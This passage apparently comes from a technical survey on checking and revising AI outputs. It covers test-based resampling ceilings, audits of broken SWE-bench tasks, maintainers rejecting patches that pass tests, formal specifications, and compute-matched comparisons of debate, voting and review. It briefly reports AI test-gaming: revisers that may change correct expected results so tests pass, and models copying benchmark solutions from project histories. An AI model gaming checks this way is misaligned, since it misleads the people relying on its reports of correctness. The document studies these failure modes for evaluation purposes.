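Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the verdict and that the content of the message matters little. Their results support this for three of the tasks, but not for Blocksworld, where reporting the first error raised the share of solved problems from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% for 25 fresh attempts. Listing every error did not help further. Perhaps GPT-4 could keep the steps before the first error and replan the rest, much as PaLM 2 did when Tyen and colleagues gave it the location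 of its first mistake.

For repair, then, the verdict generally matters more than the message, because it stops the reviser from changing right answers and identifies a right one when it appears. The message matters when the model can use it to improve its next attempt. Giving the model the message also makes the prompt longer each round if the prompt includes every earlier attempt.

### Resampling until the tests pass

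Fresh attempts worked well in these experiments because the checking programs were sound. When wrong answers can also pass, Stroebl and colleagues show that resampling has a ceiling. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, that right attempts always pass, and that a wrong attempt passes with probability f. The pipeline stops at the first attempt that passes, and the probability that this attempt is right is

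p / (p + (1 − p)f).

More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make a passing answer more trustworthy, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. In an invented example with p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, however many attempts are made.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
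|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | under 1% |

A stronger model that solves this problem 75% of the time would do better with one untested attempt than the weaker model would with unlimited tested attempts. A sound check never passes a wrong answer, so f is zero and the ceiling on accuracy is 100%, provided the generator can solve the problem at all.

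Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling by using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python tasks, as the check. They then ran much larger test suites on the programs that passed to see which were correct. Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

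More attempts can also make the outcome worse if wrong programs do harm. Easy problems usually get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues tested this with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four. When the harm was great enough, it was better to make no attempts. The best limit was much higher for some models when wrong programs did little harm.

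These models are old and the tasks easy, so the measured ceilings don't apply to current models, but the formula still does. The problem also affects training, because a critic that is rewarded when a revised program passes the tests gets that reward even if the program is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose the problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

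In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem requires a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

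OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. These had passed an earlier screening in which three experts reviewed each problem, so even careful people overlook such flaws.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

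Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Human engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. Lenient tests are probably harder to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes.

Broken tasks don't always lower a model's score. The highest-scoring model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% of them are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the missing details or seen the solutions before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test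 is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These audits concern hidden tests, where the model can't revise its work after failing. In a pipeline, the generator could see an error message naming the missing `get_annotation` function and add it. An overly strict test would then require an unnecessary revision, but the solution wouldn't necessarily be rejected. If the test contradicts the request, however, the reviser can pass it only by making correct work wrong.

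### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

Even when tests correctly show that code works, they may miss other reasons not to use it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the software's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

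Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them judge the original human-written patches. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had used them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main task, according to daily.dev's summary of the study.

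The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) had a similar result on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before anyone could use it, because of missing tests, formatting problems or poor quality. METR researchers judged these patches by hand, and one of them commented that the sample was too small to take the exact numbers seriously.

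A pipeline could catch the formatting problems with another deterministic check. It is harder to write a rule for judging whether code is clear and fits the rest of a project, so a person or a model still has to review that.

### Tests written by the generator

Benchmarks come with tests written by people, but in everyday work the generator often has to write its own because no suitable test exists. Such a test can expose a coding slip, but it will probably miss an error that comes from using the wrong rule. Suppose the model that wrote the faulty median function also tests it. If the error was a slip in coding the correct rule for even-length lists, the test will expect the right value and the code will fail. If the model treats either middle value as acceptable, its test will probably expect the same wrong value that the code returns, and the code will pass.

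A failed test shows that at least one of the code and the expected result is wrong. The pipeline then has to determine which to change. A reviser that can edit the tests may make them pass by changing a correct expected result.

Passing tests that an agent wrote itself is weaker evidence that its code is correct. In the BOBA experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, the wrong implementations had usually passed the agents' own tests. In its 2025 study, METR checked agents' patches for failures such as missing tests for major parts of a task, and often found problems of this kind.

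Stroebl and colleagues did not study model-written tests, but they expect such tests to reject some correct programs as well as accept wrong ones, which could widen the gap between weak and strong models. None of these studies compares tests written by the model that generated the code with tests written by a person or a second model for the same code, so we can't tell from them how much an independent test writer would help.

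### From a request to a formal specification

Instead of testing code on chosen inputs, developers can write a formal specification, a precise logical description of what the code should do, and use a program to verify the code against it. This verification won't catch mistakes in the specification itself. Someone has to translate the user's informal request into the specification, and a language model doing this may get the request wrong.

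*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there isn't one. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is position 1, counting from zero. A faulty program that stops searching too early returns −1. The most common specification that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote for this task allowed −1 for every list, so it accepted the faulty program's answer.

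Soundness and completeness apply to specifications too. This one is complete because it allows every correct answer, but unsound because it also allows wrong ones. A specification that never allowed −1 would be incomplete because it would reject correct answers for lists whose numbers never decrease.

Generating several specifications and choosing the most common meaning didn't solve the problem. Of 30 attempts, eight made the same error and only five were right, so the most common meaning was wrong.

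Dai and colleagues try to make such shared errors less likely by having the model write specifications in two artificial languages. They build both languages from fragments of the model's earlier attempts, but design them so that a specification has a different structure in each. The pipeline accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves that a version in one language means the same as a version in the other.

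The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct. The "translate back" method translates a specification into ordinary language and back, and accepts it if the meaning stays the same.

| Method | GPT-5.4 mini, HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 21.4 | 9.0 | 49.0 | 32.1 |
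| Translate back | 28.3 | 11.1 | 76.0 | 42.7 |
| Most common meaning | 41.7 | 27.7 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| Agreement between two languages | 52.3 | 50.4 | 81.3 | 68.7 |

HumanEval+ is HumanEval with additional tests, and the Qwen figures are for the model with extended reasoning. The researchers counted a specification as correct if it rejected none of the reference answers, the solver confirmed at least 80% of them, and it caught every faulty program in a test set. Some flawed specifications may therefore have counted as correct because the test set didn't include a faulty program they would have missed.

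The new method was the most reliable in each case, but it accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting for the most common meaning gave a specification for 73% and 49%. The new method may be more reliable partly because it accepted specifications mainly on easier tasks. It also used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

Using the two languages reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them. Among pairs of wrong specifications for HumanEval+, the share with the same meaning was 25.2% when the model wrote both in the usual language and 21.9% when they came from different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

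Some requests have no single correct translation. One task is to check whether a word or any rotation of it occurs in another word, but the request doesn't specify the answer when the word being searched for is empty. Most specifications in one artificial language required "true" in that case, and most in the other required "false". A pipeline could ask the user when specifications disagree like this.

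### Protecting correct work with regression tests

A regression test checks that something that worked before a change still works afterwards. SWE-bench uses regression tests alongside tests for the requested fix. A pipeline can run regression tests before and after each revision and go back to the earlier version if a test that passed now fails, which keeps the break rate, as measured by those tests, at zero.

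Reitich's experiment started with programs that already passed their tests, and revision broke some of them. Rerunning the tests and restoring the old version after a failure would have saved all the broken programs. This rule requires tests that the pipeline can run, but not a reliable reviewer.

The tests protect only the behaviour they cover. Maimon and colleagues measured this by running CWM's programs on the example tests included in each question and on larger private test suites. The repair and break rates below are calculated from their published shares for CodeContests.

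| Tests | Passed before revision | Passed after revision | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the question | 66.7% | 82.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Private tests | 57.8% | 63.2% | 25% | 9% |

CWM revised these programs using predicted test results, so actually running the example tests might have prevented some of the breaks. Most would still have gone unnoticed, because revision broke 5.0% of all the programs on the private tests but only 1.2% on the examples. At least three-quarters of the programs it broke on the private tests therefore showed no new failure on the examples.

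Epoch AI warns that a patch can pass all the tests for a SWE-bench problem and still introduce a bug they don't cover. A revision may also make the code slower or harder to maintain without failing a test.

Regression tests can block a correct revision. If a test passes only when an existing bug is present, fixing the bug makes the test fail. The same happens when the user asks for a change in behaviour and the tests still check for the old behaviour. Someone has to update those tests before the pipeline can use them to decide which version to keep.

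## Comparing kinds of review at equal compute

Part of the gain from a review stage may come from the extra compute it uses. Suppose a task description takes 1,000 tokens and a draft takes 4,000. The reviewer reads both and writes a 2,000-token review. The reviser reads all three and writes a new 4,000-token version.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
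| Review | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Revision | 7,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| All three | 13,000 | 10,000 | 23,000 |

The pipeline uses 4.6 times as many tokens as a single draft, or 2.5 times as many if only output tokens are counted. Its relative cost falls between these two figures because providers usually charge more for output than for input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the pipeline costs three times as much as a single draft.

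More generally, with t tokens in the task, d in each draft and v in the review, the pipeline uses as many tokens as

3 + (2v + d)/(t + d)

drafts. A review as long as the draft, on a task with a very short description, brings the total close to six.

Token use also depends on the kind of review. Song estimated that a typical working session runs to more than 50,000 tokens. A same-session reviewer that rereads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 uses about as many tokens as seven fresh-context reviews of 7,000 each, although caching can narrow the gap in cost.

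A separate review can be compared with three other uses of the same compute. Generating more independent drafts tests whether another attempt would have done as well. Letting the model think longer before the first draft tests whether it only needed more computation. Asking for a second pass in the same session tests whether a new context or a new model adds anything beyond the request to look again.

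### Which baseline can settle the question

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi developed Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE) to make such comparisons for multi-agent systems, in which several model calls use one another's output. Its accounting also works for review. It tracks six resources without adding them together. The table shows these resources for the example, with the same assumed prices.

| Resource | Review pipeline | Four independent drafts |
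|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | none in this example | none in this example |
| Total tokens read and written | 23,000 | 20,000 |
| Money, in input-token prices | 63,000 | 84,000 |
| Waiting time | three calls in a row | one call, if the drafts run at once |
| Independent samples | 1 | 4 |
| Runs of tests, search engines and other tools | 0 | 0 |

Four drafts use fewer tokens than the pipeline but cost more, so the experimenter has to choose which resources to match before seeing the results.

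A baseline that uses no more of those resources than the pipeline and does at least as well rules out a gain from review. To establish a gain, the pipeline has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much. If total tokens are the chosen resource and a vote among four answers matches the pipeline, the review has added nothing over voting. If the pipeline wins, it must also beat a vote among five answers, which use 25,000 tokens, to establish a gain. Even then, the gain is only over that baseline, since some other use of the tokens might do better. Small test sets make any of these results less certain.

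For a debate, PACE calculates how many independent answers would use the same number of tokens. With K agents and T rounds, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. The first term counts the answers themselves. The second counts the reading, because from the second round on, each agent reads the latest answers from the K − 1 others. Five agents and three rounds give 15 + 40r. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment this came to 22.4 answers, so a vote among five would have been far too cheap a rival. With the 1,000-token task and 4,000-token drafts above, r is 0.8 and the same debate would use as many tokens as 47 drafts.

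### Debate against voting

A vote among the first answers in a debate is a useful baseline because the debate has to produce those answers anyway. The vote always uses fewer tokens than the full debate, so if it does at least as well, the discussion did not improve the result.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, once with Qwen 2.5 7B and once with Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over both models and all benchmarks, a single run scored 67.0%. Two rounds of debate raised this to 71.5%, but a vote among the five copies' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7%. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

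The average depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where Qwen scored 76% with debate and 99% with voting. Without the arithmetic questions, voting's lead over debate shrinks from 3.1 points to about one, and debate was ahead in six of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The results show that voting accounts for most of debate's apparent gain, but not that discussion always hurts.

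Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In their model, an agent holds a number of imaginary votes for each possible answer and adds one for every answer it reads. If it starts with three votes for the right answer and one for a wrong one, then reads four answers that each have a 75% chance of being right, it adds three votes for the right answer on average. That makes six votes out of eight, which is still 75%. A single debate can move the agent towards or away from the truth, but its expected belief stays the same, so repairs and breaks cancel out on average.

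This proof assumes that agents count answers without judging them, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer that finds a contradiction in a solution. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones. To do this, a pipeline needs a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which is the reviewer's job.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues. Five of the studies compared their systems with both a single greedy pass, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and a baseline that combines several samples. In these five studies, the multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those (43%), it did not beat the combined samples.

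Only 15 of those 53 wins were clearly larger than chance under the paper's main assumptions. The 70 wins that survived aren't all evidence that communication helps, because many of the sampled baselines used fewer tokens than the systems that beat them.

Across the whole collection, multi-agent systems were on average 5.1 points less accurate than sampled baselines and 1.2 points less accurate than baselines matched on a stated resource. The second figure comes from only two studies. The collection isn't representative of the field, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits of such systems and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations.

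Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. At equal tokens, voting led by an estimated 1.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 6.5-point lead for voting to a 3.5-point lead for debate, so a modest benefit from debate is still possible.

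In a control version of the debate, each copy read answers to a different question instead of its peers' answers. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate, so much of the apparent benefit of reading other answers may come from being asked again. Debate also made the copies more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

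Communication should help more when each agent knows something the others don't. In a second task, every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. The agents could find the right candidate by sharing what they knew. Debate solved 18.2% of these problems, while a vote among 30 separate answers solved 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But guessing among the four candidates would have solved 25%, and the debate with irrelevant messages solved 24.8%, though it used 48% more tokens. A single call with all the evidence solved 92.5% with only 777 tokens. The agents rarely shared everything they knew. In just 6% of the problems, all of them mentioned both of their private criteria.

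In a further exploratory test, mixing Qwen 2.5 7B with Llama made the agents' errors less correlated but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. The task with divided evidence is artificial, and all of these models are small and older, so stronger ones may well communicate better.

### One long line of reasoning

A pipeline can let one model think for longer instead of sampling more answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. A single call could use the whole budget, while the multi-agent designs divided it among their agents.

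The experiments used Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers pass their results along, and a final call combines them. The debate design is the closest to review because two models answer and then criticise each other's answers before a final call decides. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the four models and both benchmarks.

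| Cap on thinking tokens | Single call | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single call led at 500 tokens and above. It trailed at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because none of the systems can reason usefully with so few. Its lead over the sequential design persisted at larger budgets, while its lead over debate had almost disappeared by 5,000 tokens. In further tests without a token cap, single calls to several versions of Gemini did about as well as the sequential design or slightly better.

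Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, is a partial exception. On MuSiQue, it scored three to five points higher with debate than with a single call at every token cap from 500 to 10,000. Much of this lead disappears when the single call's prompt asks the model to consider several interpretations before answering. At 2,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 44.8%, the ordinary single call 41.2%, and the single call with the longer prompt 44.9%.

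One reason may be that the caps limited thinking but didn't force the models to use the whole budget, so systems with equal caps did different amounts of thinking. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 visible thinking tokens when it worked alone, depending on which system got the question right, and about twice as many in the sequential design. The caps also didn't count the tokens used to read other calls' messages, which account for a large part of a review's compute.

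Passing work between calls can also lose a right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly only with the single call and 72 only with the sequential design. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the sequential design's reasoning but not in its final answer.

**Why extra messages add no information.** Tran and Kiela explain the single call's advantage with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single model's context and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. The theorem states that

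I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C can produce the same messages from it and then answer in the same way as someone who sees only M. The best possible answer from C is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

The result applies to an ideal reader of C. In the median example, the task and the code contain enough to identify the problem with even-length lists, so an ideal model would learn nothing from a review. A real model may miss the problem the first time and find it the second. Even running the code adds no information in this sense if the test inputs are already in the context, because an ideal model could work out the outcome without running it. Maimon and colleagues found that real models often predict the outcome wrongly.

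The inequality also assumes that the messages depend only on C and chance. A reviewer from another company may have learned a fact that the generator didn't, and a test written by someone else may show what the user wanted. In both cases the message can contain information that isn't in C.

If the model uses its context badly in a long, cluttered session, it effectively works from a damaged version of C. The messages may then contain more information about the answer than the damaged context does, and the guarantee no longer favours the single call.

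Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3 30B. When they masked tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single call stayed ahead at 30% of tokens, but the sequential design did better at 70%. When they deleted tokens, the single call kept a small lead even at the highest deletion rate. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, though by less than with a clean context.

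Of these, added sentences are the most like a cluttered working session, and the multi-agent design didn't win there. But a few irrelevant sentences are much easier to ignore than 50,000 tokens of abandoned attempts, outdated files and the model's own arguments for a mistake. Also, a fresh-context review removes the clutter, while the planner and workers in Tran and Kiela's sequential design had to cope with it. Their results therefore can't show whether a fresh review is worth its tokens after a long session.

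### Repairing a program or writing another

Code allows a cleaner comparison between revision and extra attempts, because both methods can use tests to decide when to stop. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write programs and run them on the tests. If every program failed, the model received the error messages, explained what was wrong and wrote repaired versions. The comparison method used the same tests and wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch.

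On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, GPT-4's results depended on how the budget was split between first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, up to 20 programs in all, it solved 5% more problems than with 20 fresh attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, up to 22 programs, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. Adding first drafts consistently helped, but adding repairs of the same draft hardly did. A larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is close to correct, and a draft built on a bad plan tends to stay wrong even after many repairs.

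The number of programs is an imperfect measure of compute, because the model also writes an explanation with each repair. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis counting all generated tokens and saw the same overall trends. Neither measure includes the tokens that the model reads. Counting those would make repair look somewhat worse, because a repair prompt is longer than the original question.

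Better feedback made repair much more effective. When a stronger model explained the errors, the weaker model did better at every budget than it did with self-repair or fresh attempts. However, the budgets counted programs and ignored the stronger model's higher price. In a small study of 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, replacing GPT-4's explanations with those of human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the programmers' were clearly inaccurate. As in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues, finding the error was harder than fixing it.

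Two newer studies reach different conclusions. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that fresh attempts beat self-repair for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The main test used the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The researchers started from the same failed programs in every condition and varied only what they added to the prompt. With nothing added, the model tried again from scratch. In a placebo condition, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. Other conditions added details about the failure. Comparing fresh attempts with the placebo shows the effect of rereading the model's own failed program, and comparing the placebo with full feedback shows the effect of the details.

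*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts for four models on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat fresh attempts for the three stronger models but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, and it used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The two studies suggest that repair becomes worthwhile once a model is good enough to use an error message. However, HumanEval's tasks are short and easy, so strong models have few failures to repair.

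All three studies revise only programs that have failed a test, so their results don't include the harm done when revision breaks correct work. Review without tests would also have to fix enough programs to make up for that harm.

### More answers or more checks

A pipeline that chooses among several answers can use its compute to produce more answers or to check each one more carefully. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared self-consistency with a system that had a verifier check every solution several times and then chose the one with the best average score.

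With S solutions and V checks of each, the cost in units of one solution is

S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In the main experiment, λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore cost as much as 520 unchecked solutions. Earlier work had compared the methods at an equal number of solutions, which made the verifier look four times as efficient as voting. At equal compute, the ranking was often the opposite.

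| Generator and problems | Extra compute for the verifier to match voting | Improvement over voting's best result | Extra compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, competition maths | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The first verifier was a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to check solutions, while the other two models checked solutions without extra training. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking became the better use of compute only beyond that point. The maths set had 128 problems, so an improvement of 3.8% is at most about five problems.

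Checking was more valuable on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. On the hardest maths problems, the trained verifier improved on majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024 it almost doubled voting's score, but it needed 256 times as much compute. An untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute to match the trained one.

As the compute budget grew, it was best to increase both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, but to increase solutions faster. Based on the estimated growth rates, a tenfold increase in the budget should go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

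Singhi and colleagues count only the tokens a model writes, so they somewhat understate how many tokens checking uses. A verifier also has to read the solution. If the question is short and all tokens are counted, a check uses about as many tokens as three solutions, rather than two. But newer models may be better verifiers than the ones tested, and would then need fewer checks.

### Outputs that cannot be put to a vote

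Most of the evidence on equal compute comes from debate and short-answer questions, and the studies of code rely on tests. None of these experiments had a reviewer look for errors in a long report, a plan or a large change to a software project. The same methods of accounting for compute apply to such work, but the effects may differ in size.

Voting fails for reports because two correct reports on the same subject will differ in almost every sentence, so each version gets one vote. Voting on individual facts wouldn't fix this, because a report also needs a consistent argument and structure.

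For outputs like these, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the system with several independent drafts plus one call that reads them all and chooses or combines them. In the example at the start of this section, two drafts use 10,000 tokens. A call that reads the task and both drafts, then writes a combined version, uses another 13,000. The total of 23,000 is the same as for draft, review and revision. The realistic alternative to one review is therefore two drafts and a merge, which is considerably weaker than a vote among four or five drafts.

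The final call may favor whichever draft comes first, as Reitich's model did, or combine sections that contradict each other. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, a similar design that used further calls to combine several answers scored 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens. Beating a badly merged draft is therefore weak evidence that a review is worthwhile. A useful second baseline is the draft most similar to the others. PACE's software supports this method, which doesn't need a model to judge the drafts.

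If the pipeline can run tests, it doesn't need the merging call. It can use 20,000 tokens to draft four versions and keep one that passes. For a fair comparison, the review pipeline needs the same tests, since otherwise the tests could explain any difference in results.

### An experiment to separate the kinds of review

None of the studies above separates the effects of a new session, a different model and the content of the review while keeping compute equal. An experiment could do so by starting every comparison from the same drafts.

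Two models of similar ability, A and B, would each carry out many realistic tasks in ordinary working sessions. The experimenters would save each session when the model submits its draft, then judge the draft with tests or experts that the pipeline can't consult. The models would have made the errors themselves, and the saved sessions would include any mistaken reasoning that led to them. The experimenters would keep the correct drafts too, so that they could measure how often review breaks a correct draft.

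The model that generated the drafts would revise each one in a new session with the same instructions. Only the material it receives would change.

| Version | What the reviser receives | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | the draft and a request to correct any errors | the original draft | revision without a review |
| Irrelevant review | the draft and a review of some other draft | bare request | the effect of extra text |
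| Same-session review | a review from the original session | irrelevant review | the content of the review |
| Fresh-context review | a review by the same model in a new session | same-session review | the new context |
| Cross-model review | a review by the other model in a new session | fresh-context review | the change of model |

All reviewers would see the original request and get the same instructions in the same language, which Song's experiments didn't ensure. Each model would review both sets of drafts, as in the crossed design of Xiang and colleagues. The experimenters could add a trained critic and compare it with the same model before training. They could also repeat all the versions with test results in every prompt to show how much review adds to a deterministic check.

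The irrelevant review should match a real one in length and tone and concern a similar task. But if it misleads the reviser into breaking correct work, the real reviews will look more valuable than they are. The bare request guards against this because it contains no review that could mislead.

The experimenters would fix a total token budget for each task and record tokens read, tokens written and money spent separately. Two other systems would get the same budget. One would write new drafts and merge them, and the other would think for longer before writing its only draft.

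After a long session, a same-session review will use far more tokens than a fresh one. Under the rule from PACE, the comparison still supports a conclusion if the fresh review does better, because it did so with fewer tokens. If the same-session review does better, the comparison is undecided until the fresh reviewer gets the same number of tokens, for example to run several separate reviews.

The experiment would report how often each version repairs incorrect drafts and how often it breaks correct ones. These invented results for 100 drafts, 80 of them correct, show how to read those rates.

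| Version | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant review | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| Same-session review | 5 | 3 | 82 |
| Fresh-context review | 7 | 2 | 85 |
| Cross-model review | 8 | 3 | 85 |
| New drafts and a merge | 10 | 4 | 86 |

Here the content of the review adds two correct outputs, and the new context adds three. Changing the model repairs one more output but breaks another, so the total stays the same. Spending the same tokens on new drafts works slightly better than the fresh review, which a developer would choose from the first four rows alone.

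Differences this small could easily be chance with 100 tasks. Even with 500 tasks, if 80% of the drafts were correct, only 100 would need repair. If one reviewer repaired 20% of those and another repaired 30%, the difference would not be statistically significant, at about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. With 1,000 tasks, it would be about 2.3.

The experimenters would also have to choose their prompts on a separate set of tasks, because a team that tries 20 review prompts and reports only the best risks reporting a gain that isn't real. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. Picking the best one and ignoring the search falsely found a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the evaluation took the search into account.

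## Pipelines that combine several kinds of review

Developers usually combine fresh sessions, repeated reviews, tests and human judgement, then report how well the whole pipeline worked. They rarely add the stages one at a time, as the experiment above would. Most of the figures below come from the people who built the systems.

### An olympiad pipeline with five clean reviews

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants must write full proofs. One general-purpose model fills every role, and it can't search the web or run code.

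| Step | What the model receives | What it returns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve | the problem, with instructions that stress rigour | a draft proof or partial results | the draft is usually poor |
| 2. Improve | its own draft | a better draft | it keeps a bad plan |
| 3. Review | the problem and the proof | a list of errors and gaps | it misses errors or raises false alarms |
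| 4. Check the list (optional) | the reported problems | the list without mistaken complaints | it deletes a real error |
| 5. Revise | the proof and the list | a new proof, which goes back to step 3 | it breaks a correct step |
| 6. Decide | the results of repeated reviews | accept or reject | it accepts a flawed proof |

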